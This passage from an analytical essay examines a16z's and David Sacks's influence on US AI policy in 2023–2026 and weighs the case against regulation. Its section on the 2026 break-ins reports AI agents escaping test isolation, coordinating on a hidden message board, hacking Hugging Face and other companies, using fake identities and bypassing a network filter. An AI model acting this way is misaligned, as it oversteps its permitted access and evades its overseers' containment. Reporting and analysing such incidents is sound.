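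a16z's *The Evidence Gap* admits that this test is hard to apply to AI, because judges seldom have systematic data on either costs or benefits. The admission hurts the firm's case more than it seems to. A company that challenges a law has to show that the burden is clearly excessive, so if nobody can measure either side, the law should normally survive. When a state's aim is to prevent a catastrophe, the benefit depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Suppose a law costs companies $100 million a year and would cut the yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of whatever that risk is. At a yearly risk of 1% the law is worth $1 billion, and at 0.01% it is worth $10 million. A judge can't say which side is heavier without choosing a number that a16z hasn't supplied.

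In *Who Regulates AI?*, a16z makes a better argument, objecting that many state bills regulate how developers build models instead of how people misuse them. A developer usually builds one model for the whole country. If California and Texas demand different training methods, it can't comply with both by adjusting the product for each state, as a carmaker might. That is a good reason for Congress to set the rules on frontier models, but a weaker reason to cancel the states' rules before Congress has written any, as the ban in the tax bill would have done.

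In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national law, and lobbyists turned their attention from the President's staff to Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (2026). The companies' messages were mixed. In September, Stan (2026) noted in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's top strategist called the state-by-state route "reverse federalism", while OpenAI's president was helping to pay for a campaign to override the states.

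### The first outside call

Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (February 2026) is the fullest account of a16z's part in government AI policy. It reports that the firm was regularly "the first outside call" for top White House officials and senior Republican aides considering action on AI. They called Collin McCune, its chief lobbyist. A former White House official told the reporters, Birnbaum and Seddiq, that the firm had a veto over virtually every AI proposal. A source close to the White House said the firm had helped draft the December order.

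The White House denied that any company had such power. Its spokesman, Kush Desai, said Trump and his advisers listened to business leaders but served only the interests of the American people, and that only the President could veto anything. McCune also said that Trump alone made the administration's AI policy.

Most of Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and "veto" is probably an exaggeration. But the denial doesn't contradict the main claim, because a President can make every decision himself and still hear from one company first. McCune had worked on the defence bill with the House majority leader, the chairman of the Senate's commerce committee and Sacks. The bill's failure shows that the firm couldn't get whatever it wanted through Congress, but it doesn't refute the claim, because a veto is the power to stop things. Testing for a veto would require a list of the rules that officials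 considered and then dropped, and no such list is public.

Better evidence comes from New York, where a state legislator, Alex Bores, was writing a safety law for frontier models. He had already agreed that the strictest duties should fall only on the largest developers, and he asked a16z how to define a small one. By his account, the firm suggested any company with up to $50 billion a year in revenue from AI products. That is a hundred times the limit in California's SB 53, and it would have classed OpenAI and Anthropic as small. This is only one side's account, and people often open a negotiation with a number they don't expect to get. But a firm worried mainly about start-ups could have protected nearly all of them by asking for $1 billion.

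a16z also took a harder line than some of the largest technology companies. Microsoft and Amazon told legislators they could accept a compromise on national standards, while a16z rejected proposals that would put major new duties on developers. Jai Ramaswamy, its chief legal officer, said that big companies can afford to compromise because they have lawyers and compliance budgets, and that a few people in a garage can't. He is right about small developers, but whether that matters depends on the size of the exemption, and his firm had the chance to choose an exemption in New York.

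In mid-December 2025 a16z published an outline of a national AI law. Developers would have to disclose basic facts about their models, such as what they are for and how they protect children, and prosecutors would charge people who misuse them. Congressional aides told Bloomberg that leading Republicans were treating the outline as a starting point. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposes the firm on state laws, said the outline did too little about the threats from AI itself.

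### The money

The investors also tried to change who sat in Congress. In August 2025 a16z helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It backs politicians of both parties who want a single national framework for AI. It raised more than $125 million that year, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*.

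The super PAC's advertisements often didn't mention AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) explains that the group copied this strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, which had done well in 2024 by talking about issues voters already cared about, such as immigration. The super PAC had good reason to avoid the subject of AI, since its position was the less popular one. In a survey the article cites, 58% of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. The group's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said it wanted a "smart national regulatory framework" that would protect consumers, create jobs and beat China.

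Andreessen Horowitz donated more than $115.5 million for the 2026 elections, according to a *New York Times* count cited in Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. Not all of it was about AI. About $47.5 million (41%) went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee, and another $12 million went to Trump's committee. Musk later surpassed the firm as a donor, spending roughly $224 million on Republicans in Texas, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

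People who want stricter rules also had money. Anthropic pledged $20 million to a rival committee, Public First. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies and their leaders, including money from both sides. The centre, which campaigns for limits on political money, argues that such spending shapes which bills politicians support once in office.

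Leading the Future's most expensive target was Bores, a candidate for Congress. It spent $27.38 million on primary elections, including $8 million against him, and he lost in June, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The committee did worse in November. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost her seat after the committee's Republican arm and an allied committee had spent $4.8 million supporting her. Two House candidates it had helped through their primaries, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, also lost.

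Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that dozens of the committee's other candidates won, but that most had been expected to. A committee that backed 40 candidates with a 97% chance each and five with an even chance each could expect about 41 wins out of 45 even if its money made no difference. So neither its wins nor its losses show what effect its money had. Democrats also did very well everywhere in November.

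The committee's opponents think its money works mainly as a threat. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, said the committee wanted to "intimidate" legislators out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety". A politician who saw $8 million spent against Bores might quietly drop a bill, and that effect wouldn't show up in election results. But the threat must have weakened after November, when several candidates won by running against the industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already backed out of a further $25 million donation in September.

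John O'Farrell, a former a16z partner who had worked with the donors, criticized them in *We Can’t Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*. He argued that AI might cure cancer and also speed up biological risks that nobody is ready for. He thought the country needed legislators informed and independent enough to deal with both.

### The halt of June 2026

In early June 2026, Trump signed a light-touch executive order on frontier models, which Sacks praised for ruling out a licensing system. Less than two weeks later, Trump's government forced two of the world's most capable models off the market.

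On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own employees. The company couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its statement, reproduced in Willison's *Statement on the US government directive* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that the company also said it had about 90 minutes' warning.

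Mythos was unusually good at finding ways to break into computer systems, and Fable was a public version with safeguards against such use. The government seems to have worried that somebody had found a way around the safeguards. Two weeks later, Duque (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* that the two sides still disagreed about the facts.

Sacks, who had left the White House in March, defended the halt the next day. "Fable is Mythos with guardrails," he wrote, and if the guardrails fail, "you’ve exposed Mythos and its advanced cyber capabilities to people who shouldn’t have them" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Export Control for Fable and Mythos*). He said it was now up to Anthropic to act.

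This is a good argument, and people who want tests before release have made it for years. If failed safeguards are reason enough to withdraw a model from every customer, the safeguards should be tested before the model is released. By the same reasoning, publishing the weights of a model as capable as Mythos would expose its abilities to everyone.

Sacks could reply that stopping one model for a known fault is very different from making every model wait for inspection. But inspecting models before launch could prevent some sudden shutdowns. A start-up that had built its product on Fable would probably have preferred a month's delay before the launch to a sudden shutdown afterwards.

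Around the time of the halt, Andreessen published a long satirical post on X about AI regulation in general. Half of it mocked regulation, joking that earlier regulators would have banned the horse-drawn carriage. The other half ironically praised the order regulation would bring and the compliance industry it would create. Coinlive, relaying the news service Odaily, reports that he reached no single conclusion. He is not known to have commented on the halt itself.

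In Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), the technology writer Mike Masnick argued that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz wanted access and power and had never really cared about policy. He cited the July 2024 podcast on which they explained their support for Trump. They complained at length that Biden would not meet them, although his chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary had, and they described a three-hour dinner with Trump. Their remarks show that access mattered to them, but they also objected to specific policies on AI and cryptocurrency on the same podcast, so they may have cared about both.

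Horowitz argued on that podcast that governments should regulate AI when something happens that needs regulating. He said that acting in advance would be like outlawing cars because somebody might build an uncontrollable one that goes 500 miles an hour. The June halt came close to what he had asked for, in that the government waited for a specific problem before acting. Because it had prepared so little, it used a blunt export rule that shut out every American customer as well.

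### The accord, and the bill in Congress

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

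SB 1047 would also have required an outside auditor. California could have sued a company that refused one, whereas a company that refuses one under the accord would only be embarrassed. Embarrassment matters to a company that sells to hospitals and banks, but it is least likely to restrain one that is about to fall behind a competitor. Every signatory was a very large company, which fits Sacks's warning in August that voluntary standards would become compulsory ones that large companies had written. But no start-up has to join, so for now the accord places no burden on Little Tech.

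Before the November elections, Republican leaders in the Senate and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a much stronger measure, a bill that would let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. After the Democrats won, Sacks said on *All-In* that it was "100%" certain they would push for AI legislation, Freedom Bunker reports. He predicted that a federal department would block the release of models until developers dealt with its complaints about misinformation, and he expected this to end in "a surveillance and censorship state".

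He has a point about the danger, since an agency that can block a model for helping hackers might also block one for its politics. Legislators could reduce that risk by listing the permitted grounds for blocking a model, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and by letting courts make the final decision. The bill under negotiation already includes a right to go to court. In June the administration sent Anthropic a letter that gave no specific reasons, and Sacks defended its decision.

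The investors had spent two years trying to move AI law from the states to Washington, presumably expecting Washington to stay friendly. A national law that overrides state laws protects companies only while its own terms are mild, and a future Congress can change those terms for the whole country at once.

### Does the charge of capture apply to the investors?

The investors accuse Anthropic of using its influence to get rules that suit its business, but a16z is open to the same accusation. It doubled its spending on federal lobbying in 2025, to $3.53 million, and reportedly helped to draft an order that would spare its companies from state laws. A former a16z partner was advising the President on AI at the time. The firm has also invested in ten of the world's 15 most valuable venture-backed private companies, according to PitchBook figures cited by Birnbaum and Seddiq, so it represents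 some very large companies as well as start-ups.

The firm answers that capture means using the state to keep competitors out, and that it wants to let them in. a16z's *The Precautionary Empire* says the real bootleggers are the established companies that help pay for advocacy groups, whose "primary tool" is fear. Andreessen also defended the lobbying itself on the firm's podcast in January 2026, saying that in theory every venture firm and technology company should be involved in politics, and that he and Horowitz had decided the stakes were too high to stay out.

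Cancelling a state law does not shut out new companies, as a licence would have. The firm's support for open models even works against some of its own holdings, since a free model takes customers from OpenAI, in which it has a stake. Stigler's best-known examples of regulatory capture were barriers to entry, and in that narrow sense the charge mostly fails.

But an industry can also bend the rules by getting rid of them, which Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, calls corrosive capture. A mining company that persuades the government to stop inspecting mines helps its competitors as much as itself, but it doesn't make miners any safer. The charge of capture fits a16z better in this sense, especially in New York, where the exemption it proposed would have covered every AI laboratory. It would be unfair to say that officials did only what the firm wanted. Sacks and Krishnan shared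 its views before they took office, so they may not have needed persuading, and the Action Plan's provisions on weapons and interpretability went further than a16z's own proposals.

Whether a16z was weakening useful protection or removing useless paperwork depends on how much danger the rules would have prevented. Legislators who want to prevent an AI catastrophe have no count of past deaths to cite, as mine inspectors do from the years before inspections began, and the investors who helped write the government's policy never offered an estimate instead.

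## Did their view of the risk change between 2023 and 2026?

None of the investors gave a series of estimates, so looking for a change of mind means comparing their earlier and later remarks. Sacks is the most useful case because he talked about superintelligence before, during and after his time in office.

### Sacks before the White House

No remark by Sacks about superintelligence on the 2023 episodes of *All-In* has turned up. The closest match is an April 2023 episode about AutoGPT, a program that let a language model write its own list of tasks and work through it. According to Summify's *E124*, an automated summary that is unreliable for exact wording, Sacks and Friedberg thought it was too early to regulate AI and feared that rules would hold America back while other countries moved ahead. Palihapitiya wanted an agency like the Food and Drug Administration to approve models before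 companies could sell them. By May 2025, he was asking whether people should "fear autocomplete". He seems to have changed his mind about regulation more than his co-hosts did, but neither remark shows how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

Sacks was more forthcoming on X. *OpenAI's nightmare* (Goldman, 2024) quotes posts that Sacks had reportedly deleted by the time Trump chose him as an adviser. He wrote that he favoured faster technological progress but found "something unsettling" about OpenAI's declared mission to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He approved of the mission if it motivated OpenAI's staff to build good products, but "to the extent it might actually succeed, it's a reason for concern". Goldman gives no date for the posts.

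He worried about what would happen if OpenAI succeeded, but he was unsure it would succeed. Someone with this view can become less worried by deciding that nobody is close to building superintelligence, even if he still thinks it would be just as dangerous.

Despite his unease, Sacks didn't want regulation. When Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, Sacks wrote that America's one unparalleled asset was AI innovation in "a completely free and unregulated market", and that this had just ended.

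### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks posted a long note on X, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces in full. He wrote that the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He thought the opposite was happening. Four of his claims can be checked against later events.

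1. The leading models had similar scores, and companies kept overtaking each other.
2. No model was improving itself at a runaway pace.
3. Models were becoming specialised in areas such as coding or mathematics.
4. People were still needed to give models their goals, prompt them heavily and check the results.

He added that the AI race was "highly dynamic so this could change". It would therefore be unfair to treat the post as a forecast, though AI has since moved in the direction it described.

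Sacks was answering the best-known version of the warning, associated with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which depends on a rapid take-off. Evidence against such a take-off should make people who rely on that version less worried, but other versions don't depend on it. Christiano argued in 2018 that progress would probably be gradual, and in 2023 he still put the probability of an AI takeover at about 20%. In the gradual version, companies and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals are doing so, until people can no longer take back control. Competition, which Sacks saw as the safeguard, would then be part of the cause. According to Axios, Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026 and wrote that he expected people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment.

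Sacks also quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between many combinations of people and AI instead of "a single dominant AGI". Such a balance might work if the AI systems have different faults and check each other, but it works less well if they share a fault or cooperate.

### How the four claims have held up

The leading models still scored close together in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points each in early September. By the end of the month, Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Sacks was right about this, at least for released models.

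A close race offers only limited reassurance, because a rapid take-off could begin with several companies almost level. If progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. Suppose a company is three months behind the leader. By several estimates, the length of the tasks that the best AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, so the leader can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If progress sped up until the length doubled every two weeks, three months would cover six or seven doublings, and the leader could handle tasks about 90 times as long.

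The claim about self-improvement has also held, though AI now does far more of the research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced these ratings, so they need outside confirmation. If AI progress were running away, each gain should arrive sooner than the last. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 Epoch had measured before. Test scores are an imperfect measure of research ability, but they show no sign of self-sustaining acceleration.

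Simple arithmetic suggests that most of the acceleration from automating AI research would come late, so steady progress now doesn't rule it out. If AI did 26% of the research instantly and gave no help with the rest, the whole would still take 74% as long, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times, unless a shortage of chips held up the experiments. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Later that month Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on self-improvement, Freedom Bunker reports. Both men were describing something they expected but had not observed.

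Sacks's prediction about specialisation was his least accurate. Start-ups do build specialised products, as he expected, but the strongest models underlying them are general. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Epoch's hardest set of mathematics problems and was the first model that OpenAI placed in its highest category for hacking ability. In November a mathematician at Anthropic claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of Claude, a model best known for programming. Nobody had verified the proof, but few people in 2025 would have expected such a model to help with it.

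AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves, such as running programs or using websites, still need people, though for less of the work. In September 2026, OpenAI found that a person had needed to step in on more than half of the successful tasks its agents had worked on for four to eight hours. That supports Sacks, but in August 2025 he had described a person repeatedly prompting a model and checking its output, which is much closer supervision than an agent gets when it is left alone for most of a working day.

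His prediction about jobs is harder to judge and has little to do with extinction. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, contrasted it with a survey that found layoffs had risen 140% that July, with nearly half of them linked to AI and "technological updates". Employers can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so the survey doesn't settle whether he was right.

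Sacks's most important claim, that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, was severely tested the following summer.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to METR, a research organisation that measures what AI can do. About 700 joined the attack.

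The early reports were fairly calm. At the end of July, *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the agents had reached four accounts and that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and possible to stop. A month later, after OpenAI had given outside researchers access to its records, Newton (2026) titled his column *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. These judgments are compatible, because hundreds of agents could organise themselves well even if their hacking was clumsy.

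The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* reports that Anthropic's agents attacked three companies after accidentally getting internet access during a contest to find hidden data. It also reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found models from both companies creating fake identities to use in hacking attempts. In September OpenAI disclosed that another agent had bypassed a network filter during training and asked an outside chatbot questions.

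Sacks could say that none of these agents set its own objective. OpenAI gave them a test to pass, and METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. This is literally consistent with "still at zero", but the paperclip program that cut off the hospital's power didn't choose its own goal either. The agents also cooperated instead of restraining each other, which is some evidence against Srinivasan's balance of power, but they all belonged to one company, and models from rival companies might behave differently.

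The incidents also give some support to Andreessen's 2023 argument that engineers learn from failures and then contain them. These failures were small enough to learn from, and OpenAI changed its testing and monitoring afterwards. But Newton points out that no American rule required OpenAI to publish so much detail, so other companies might have learned much less if it had kept quiet.

Suppose an investor put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and thought such incidents twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. By Bayes' rule, he should have raised his estimate to about 2%, which would still make catastrophe unlikely.

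### What Sacks said afterwards

Sacks didn't say his view had changed. On 14 September 2026 he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", that politicians had a reason to amplify it during an election season, and that "these risks can be managed" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He wanted development to continue safely and thought a pause would let China race ahead.

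This was the latest of several explanations he had given for the fear. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 he attributed public distrust of AI to a $1 billion campaign funded by wealthy supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. In June 2026 he blamed chief executives who had hyped AI's risks without explaining its benefits, Fortune (2026) reported. Each explanation may be partly true, but none would show whether the danger had grown since 2023.

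His strongest line in the CBS interview was addressed to Amodei: "If you can't control it, then don't do it." Taken literally, this is stricter than SB 1047 or any other law Sacks had opposed, because it would forbid a company to build a superintelligence until it knew how to control one. But he left that judgment to the companies, and told those that couldn't make AI safe to step aside for people who could. This assumes that such people exist, but Hubinger had said the week before that his company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, and no other company has shown that it has one.

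Sacks also found it hard to see why anyone who thought frontier AI would end humanity would run a frontier AI company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Anthropic usually answers this fair challenge by saying that others will build the technology anyway, so careful people should be among those leading its development. Sacks may not accept that, but his own argument about China has the same form.

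### "A recipe for Frankenstein"

In a clip that an X account posted on 1 December 2026, Sacks said his "biggest worry" was that a frontier company would train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species with moral status, "free to reject the instructions of humans, including its creator". He called this "a recipe for Frankenstein" and complained about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the values the company wants the model to have. Freedom Bunker reproduces the quotation without dating his remarks, so he may have made them well before December.

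Sacks may have changed the order of his worries, but nothing shows that he changed his estimate of the risk. In May 2025 he had said that the greatest danger was a government using AI to control everyone, and in this clip he put an AI that escapes control first. After the November elections, though, he was still predicting a "surveillance and censorship state". He had also already said in the same May 2025 episode that the risk from superintelligence was above zero, and in the clip he describes a danger without saying how likely it is.

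The company he blamed did change. In the deleted posts he was unsettled by OpenAI because it wanted to build AGI, whereas in the clip he is unsettled by Anthropic because of how it trains its models. He had been attacking Anthropic since October 2025 for its views on regulation, so the new complaint is consistent with an existing dispute.

Sacks still implicitly concedes that training can give a machine a disposition to disobey, which Andreessen had ruled out in 2023 on the grounds that AI isn't alive. Sacks differs from most safety researchers mainly in thinking that a company would have to teach a model to disobey, whereas they worry that it could become disobedient even if its developers train it to obey. Anthropic's published constitution in fact gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight, although it allows Claude to refuse tasks it judges to be wrong. OpenAI's agents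 broke into Hugging Face even though no one had taught them to think of themselves as a new species.

If Sacks is right about the danger, outsiders need a way to find out, before a company releases its most powerful model, how the company trained it. He has rejected the kind of agency that might do this.

### Andreessen: a more capable AI, and no new word on extinction

In June 2023 Andreessen described AI as a computer program like any other, owned and controlled by people. By 2026 he expected much more of it. In April, according to Monitor.hr's *Slušaj čovjeka koji nam je uvalio kolačiće*, a short Croatian account of his views, he listed language models, reasoning, agents and self-improving systems as four big steps in AI. Eight months earlier Sacks had offered the absence of runaway self-improvement as evidence that the doomers were wrong. The two men don't necessarily disagree, since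 a system can improve itself slowly and safely, but Andreessen was celebrating a step that some researchers fear most.

He also called both optimists and doomers naive for underestimating how strongly bureaucracies, unions and state monopolies in schooling and health care will resist change. This differs from the 2023 argument about a category error. Such resistance is quite a good reason to expect AI to transform hospitals slowly, but it gives little reason to expect a dangerous AI to stay under control, since an AI can act without these institutions' approval, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

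The next month he went on Joe Rogan's podcast, where Rogan challenged him to sell AI to the public. According to Spider's Web, he stammered before calling it a kind of alchemy that turns sand into thought. Common Dreams reports that he imagined a future programmer "overseeing an org chart of bots" numbering in the thousands. He praised a bot as a worker that never gets drunk and "never files HR complaints". He said programmers who already run 20 coding agents were working longer hours than ever. In April he had dismissed stories of AI job losses as "all fake".

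Critics mostly heard contempt for workers in the interview, but the number of bots matters more to the question of control. A manager with 1,000 bots and an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds a day to look at each one. She can check samples or have other bots do the checking, but she is no longer in control the way a person at a keyboard was in 2023. Andreessen's essay had relied on that control to explain why AI was safe. The accounts of the interview don't include any explanation from him of how people would keep that control in such an organisation.

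He has no known comment on the break-ins of July to September, though he posts so often that one may exist. The break-ins didn't meet the condition he had given Thompson for changing his mind, because the agents were working on a test that people had set. But he had also told Thompson that AI contains only "what we design into it", and nobody at OpenAI designed a secret message board or an attack on another company. This should have made him less sure of that claim, even if he still ruled out extinction.

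His interview with CSIS in June came too early to cover the break-ins, so the zero of 2023 remains his last known estimate.

### Six texts compared

The table compares six texts by the investors and their allies in government. "Little or none" means the argument is absent or minor.

| Text | Case that catastrophe is unlikely | Probability given | Regulatory capture | China | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
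| Andreessen's essay, June 2023 | Argued at length | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, October 2023 | Asserted | No | Named as an enemy | Little or none | Little or none |
| *The Little Tech Agenda*, July 2024 | None | No | Yes | Little or none | Little or none |
| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | None | No | Yes | Yes, without naming it | Little or none |
| America's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None; warns of weapons risks | No | Little or none | Yes | Yes |
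| Sacks's interview with CBS News, September 2026 | Asserted | No | Little or none | Yes | Little or none |

Only the first text contains an argument that extinction is unlikely. The investors made the other three arguments from the start and kept using them, but stopped developing the one about extinction. That change was visible by October 2023, long before any of them held office and before the incidents of 2026.

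This is partly because a manifesto for start-ups and a government plan have less reason to discuss extinction than an essay that answers people who fear it. Sacks's CBS interview is more telling, because he gave it during a national argument about extinction, a week after Coxon's resignation. He had as good a reason as Andreessen had in June 2023 to explain why catastrophe was unlikely, but he said that the risks could be managed and then talked about politicians, the companies' responsibilities and China.

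## Can the case against regulation stand without a probability?

Sacks may not have needed to explain why catastrophe was unlikely, because people can take a danger seriously and still oppose a law against it that they expect to fail. To judge that position, we have to separate how likely a catastrophe is from how much a particular rule would lower that likelihood.

### The size of the risk and the effect of a rule

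A rule lowers the risk of extinction by p × r, where p is the probability of extinction without the rule and r is the share of that probability the rule would remove. If p is 1% and the rule removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points. With 8.2 billion people alive, that saves 8.2 million lives on average. If r is zero, the rule saves nobody even when p is 50%, so its drawbacks are enough to reject it. A critic who can show that r is zero, or that the rule makes things worse, therefore does not need to estimate p.

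The investors' three main arguments are strongest as claims about r. Read that way, the capture argument is that a law written with the industry's help leaves the dangerous work untouched. SB 53, for example, may not remove much of the risk that frontier companies create, because by Anthropic's account it formalised what many of them already did. A critic could test this claim by comparing what laboratories did before and after a rule, since proof that a company lobbied for it isn't enough. Useful evidence would include the faults inspectors found, the releases they delayed, and whether they treated large companies as strictly as small ones.

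Investors who make the China argument claim that a rule moves the danger abroad. Suppose American laboratories account for four percentage points of a 5% risk, and a rule would remove one of those points. If the rule also speeds up Chinese development enough to add a point, the total risk stays at 5%. If it adds only a fifth of a point, the total falls to 4.2%. To judge which outcome is more likely, an investor would need evidence of how Chinese laboratories respond when American ones slow down, and of how much safety the Americans gain from the extra time.

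Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much depends on that gain. In Gan's scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous for a proposed ceiling on monthly risk, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. With every chip working on safety, this would take about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and a rival's distance behind allows 12 more, which makes 30. The laboratory can therefore meet both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. Nobody has measured that productivity, and the scenario's other inputs are one forecasting group's judgments. (Losing to China is also a harm in itself, and weighing it against extinction brings p back in, as the payoffs of the race showed.)

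Investors who defend open source argue that a ban on publishing a model would not keep its abilities from criminals. This is convincing if a foreign model with the same abilities is already online, but much less so if the American model would be the first. Deciding which case applies would require testing what each new model adds to an attacker's existing tools. Investors who add that open models help defenders should show how often defenders needed an open model rather than a closed one.

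*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists 14 ways a pause on AI could backfire, several of which are better versions of the investors' arguments. Badly written rules could produce "safety theater" that crowds out real safety work. Research could move to less scrupulous countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. These are good reasons to doubt a pause, but Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of them is, and most have little bearing on a law that requires reports.

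### Does delay kill?

The manifesto's charge of "murder" rests on a different argument, which is that a rule would cause deaths by slowing AI down even if it worked as intended. We can test this with rough numbers.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths. A year's delay then costs 6 million lives, and extinction would cost 8.2 billion. The delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

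6 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.07 percentage points.

The table varies the assumptions.

| Assumption | Lives lost to the delay | Reduction in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents 1% of deaths | 0.6 million | 0.007 points |
| AI prevents 10% | 6 million | 0.07 points |
| AI prevents half | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| AI prevents all deaths | 60 million | 0.73 points |
| AI prevents 10%, and the delay lasts three weeks | 0.35 million | 0.004 points |
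| AI prevents 10%, and the delay lasts 20 years | 120 million | 1.5 points |
| AI prevents 10%, and 82 billion future people also count | 6 million | 0.007 points |

Many of the people better medicine saves will be old and may gain ten years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person alive. Counting years of life instead of deaths therefore lowers the break-even point from 0.07 to about 0.02 points. Extinction is also permanent, whereas a year's delay forgoes one year of those medical benefits, provided AI arrives afterwards. The comparison changes if a short pause turns into a lasting ban, which Bostrom fears and the 20-year row only partly reflects.

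A rule can't remove more risk than there is, so even thresholds that look this low may be hard to meet if the total risk is small. The next table shows what share of the risk a one-year delay has to remove to meet its threshold, using the original assumptions.

| Risk of extinction without the delay | Share the delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | Impossible, since removing all of it isn't enough |
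| 0.1% | 73% |
| 1% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 0.73% |

Unlike the investors' other three arguments, the argument from delay depends on the probability of catastrophe. Someone who shares LeCun's estimate of below 0.01% can reject a year's delay without asking how well it would work, but at 10% even a poorly executed pause might be worth it. Andreessen puts the probability at zero, so his conclusion about delay follows easily.

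### How much risk is AI worth?

Economists have modelled the same choice more carefully. The best-known model is in *The AI Dilemma*, which Charles Jones of Stanford circulated as a working paper in 2023 and published in 2024.

In his first model, AI makes people's consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to run it. The answer depends on the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States that is about six, because officials' figures imply roughly $250,000 for a year of life and the average person consumes about $40,000. It rises as people get richer. Society should keep running the AI as long as

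value of a year of life < growth rate / yearly risk.

At a yearly risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 10, which is more than 6, so society should start. At 2%, it is 5, so society should never start. Jones made up both risks to illustrate the point, and nobody can currently tell whether the real risk is 1% or 2%.

How long society should run the AI at a 1% annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. Jones finds that society should then run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only about a sixth better than it is today. Jones finds that society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up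 57% and a 4% chance of extinction.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when society adopts AI. It also allows for AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

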